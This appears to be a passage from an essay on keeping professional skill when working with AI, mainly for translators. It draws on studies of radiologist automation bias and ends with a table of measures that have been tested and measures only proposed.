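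Using AI can make experts less likely to catch its mistakes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. On those cases, radiologists working without the AI were 32% more sensitive than those using it. Radiologists could find cancers that the AI had missed, but its false reassurance got in the way. Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists did better when they had background information about the patient. Experts can improve on the software's answer when they have information that the software lacks, such as a translator who knows what the client meant by an ambiguous clause.

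Margondai and colleagues argue that people must deliberately maintain the skill of verifying, which otherwise becomes "a signature on someone else's work". It is unclear whether translators need to practise drafting to maintain this skill, or only checking. The senior patent lawyers' gains suggest that checking can itself provide the practice. If that holds over several years, the case for regularly translating from scratch becomes much weaker. But if post-editors who never draft begin to miss more planted errors than those who do, the extra day a month would be a small amount of time to spend on protecting the skill.

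Software outages are a strong reason to preserve skill in hospitals, where patients can't wait for the system to come back. They matter less in translation, because another system is usually available and most texts can wait a day. Translators sometimes have to work without machine translation, for instance when a client forbids uploading a confidential document. The accounting firm lost its program because managers replaced it, so employers should also count their own purchasing decisions as a possible cause of such losses.

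The third reason is training successors, since a reviser who no longer writes may struggle to show a student a better sentence. If Lovett is right about shared experts, then universities, professional bodies or public funders should pay for some of this practice, because individual companies have little incentive to.

Some professionals may want to keep practicing a craft for its own sake. This gives them a reason to work unaided when they can, but a client would need another reason to pay for unaided work.

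The table separates the measures that researchers have tested from those that people have only proposed.

| Measure | Status | Result, or what a test would need to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing what the AI works on | Measured, 800 online volunteers | Felt as much in control as working alone, but less ownership |
| Drafting before using AI | Measured, about 270 professionals | More ownership, confidence and meaning than copying AI text |
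| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Measured, 240 trainee teachers | 53.5% correct against 37.3% when the AI was wrong; no clear difference when it was right |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Measured, 70 doctors | No overall gain, and up to 15% more time per case |
| AI guidance during practice | Measured, 24 surgical trainees | Faster, neater unaided suturing at the end of a week; nothing known about later |
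| Scheduled work without the tool | Proposed | How much practice keeps unaided performance steady over a year or more |
| Unaided tests, with private records of AI use | Proposed | Whether tests reveal a decline early enough to reverse it |
| Sorting training tasks by whether AI may help | Proposed | Whether students taught this way do better without AI |
| Hourly pay, stable volumes, a say in workflow | Proposed | Whether translators catch more errors, and stay longer, than under a discounted word rate |
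| Credit for the translator | Proposed | Whether named translators take more care and feel more ownership |
| Collective refusal of post-editing | Under way in Spain | Whether rates hold up and clients keep ordering translation from scratch |
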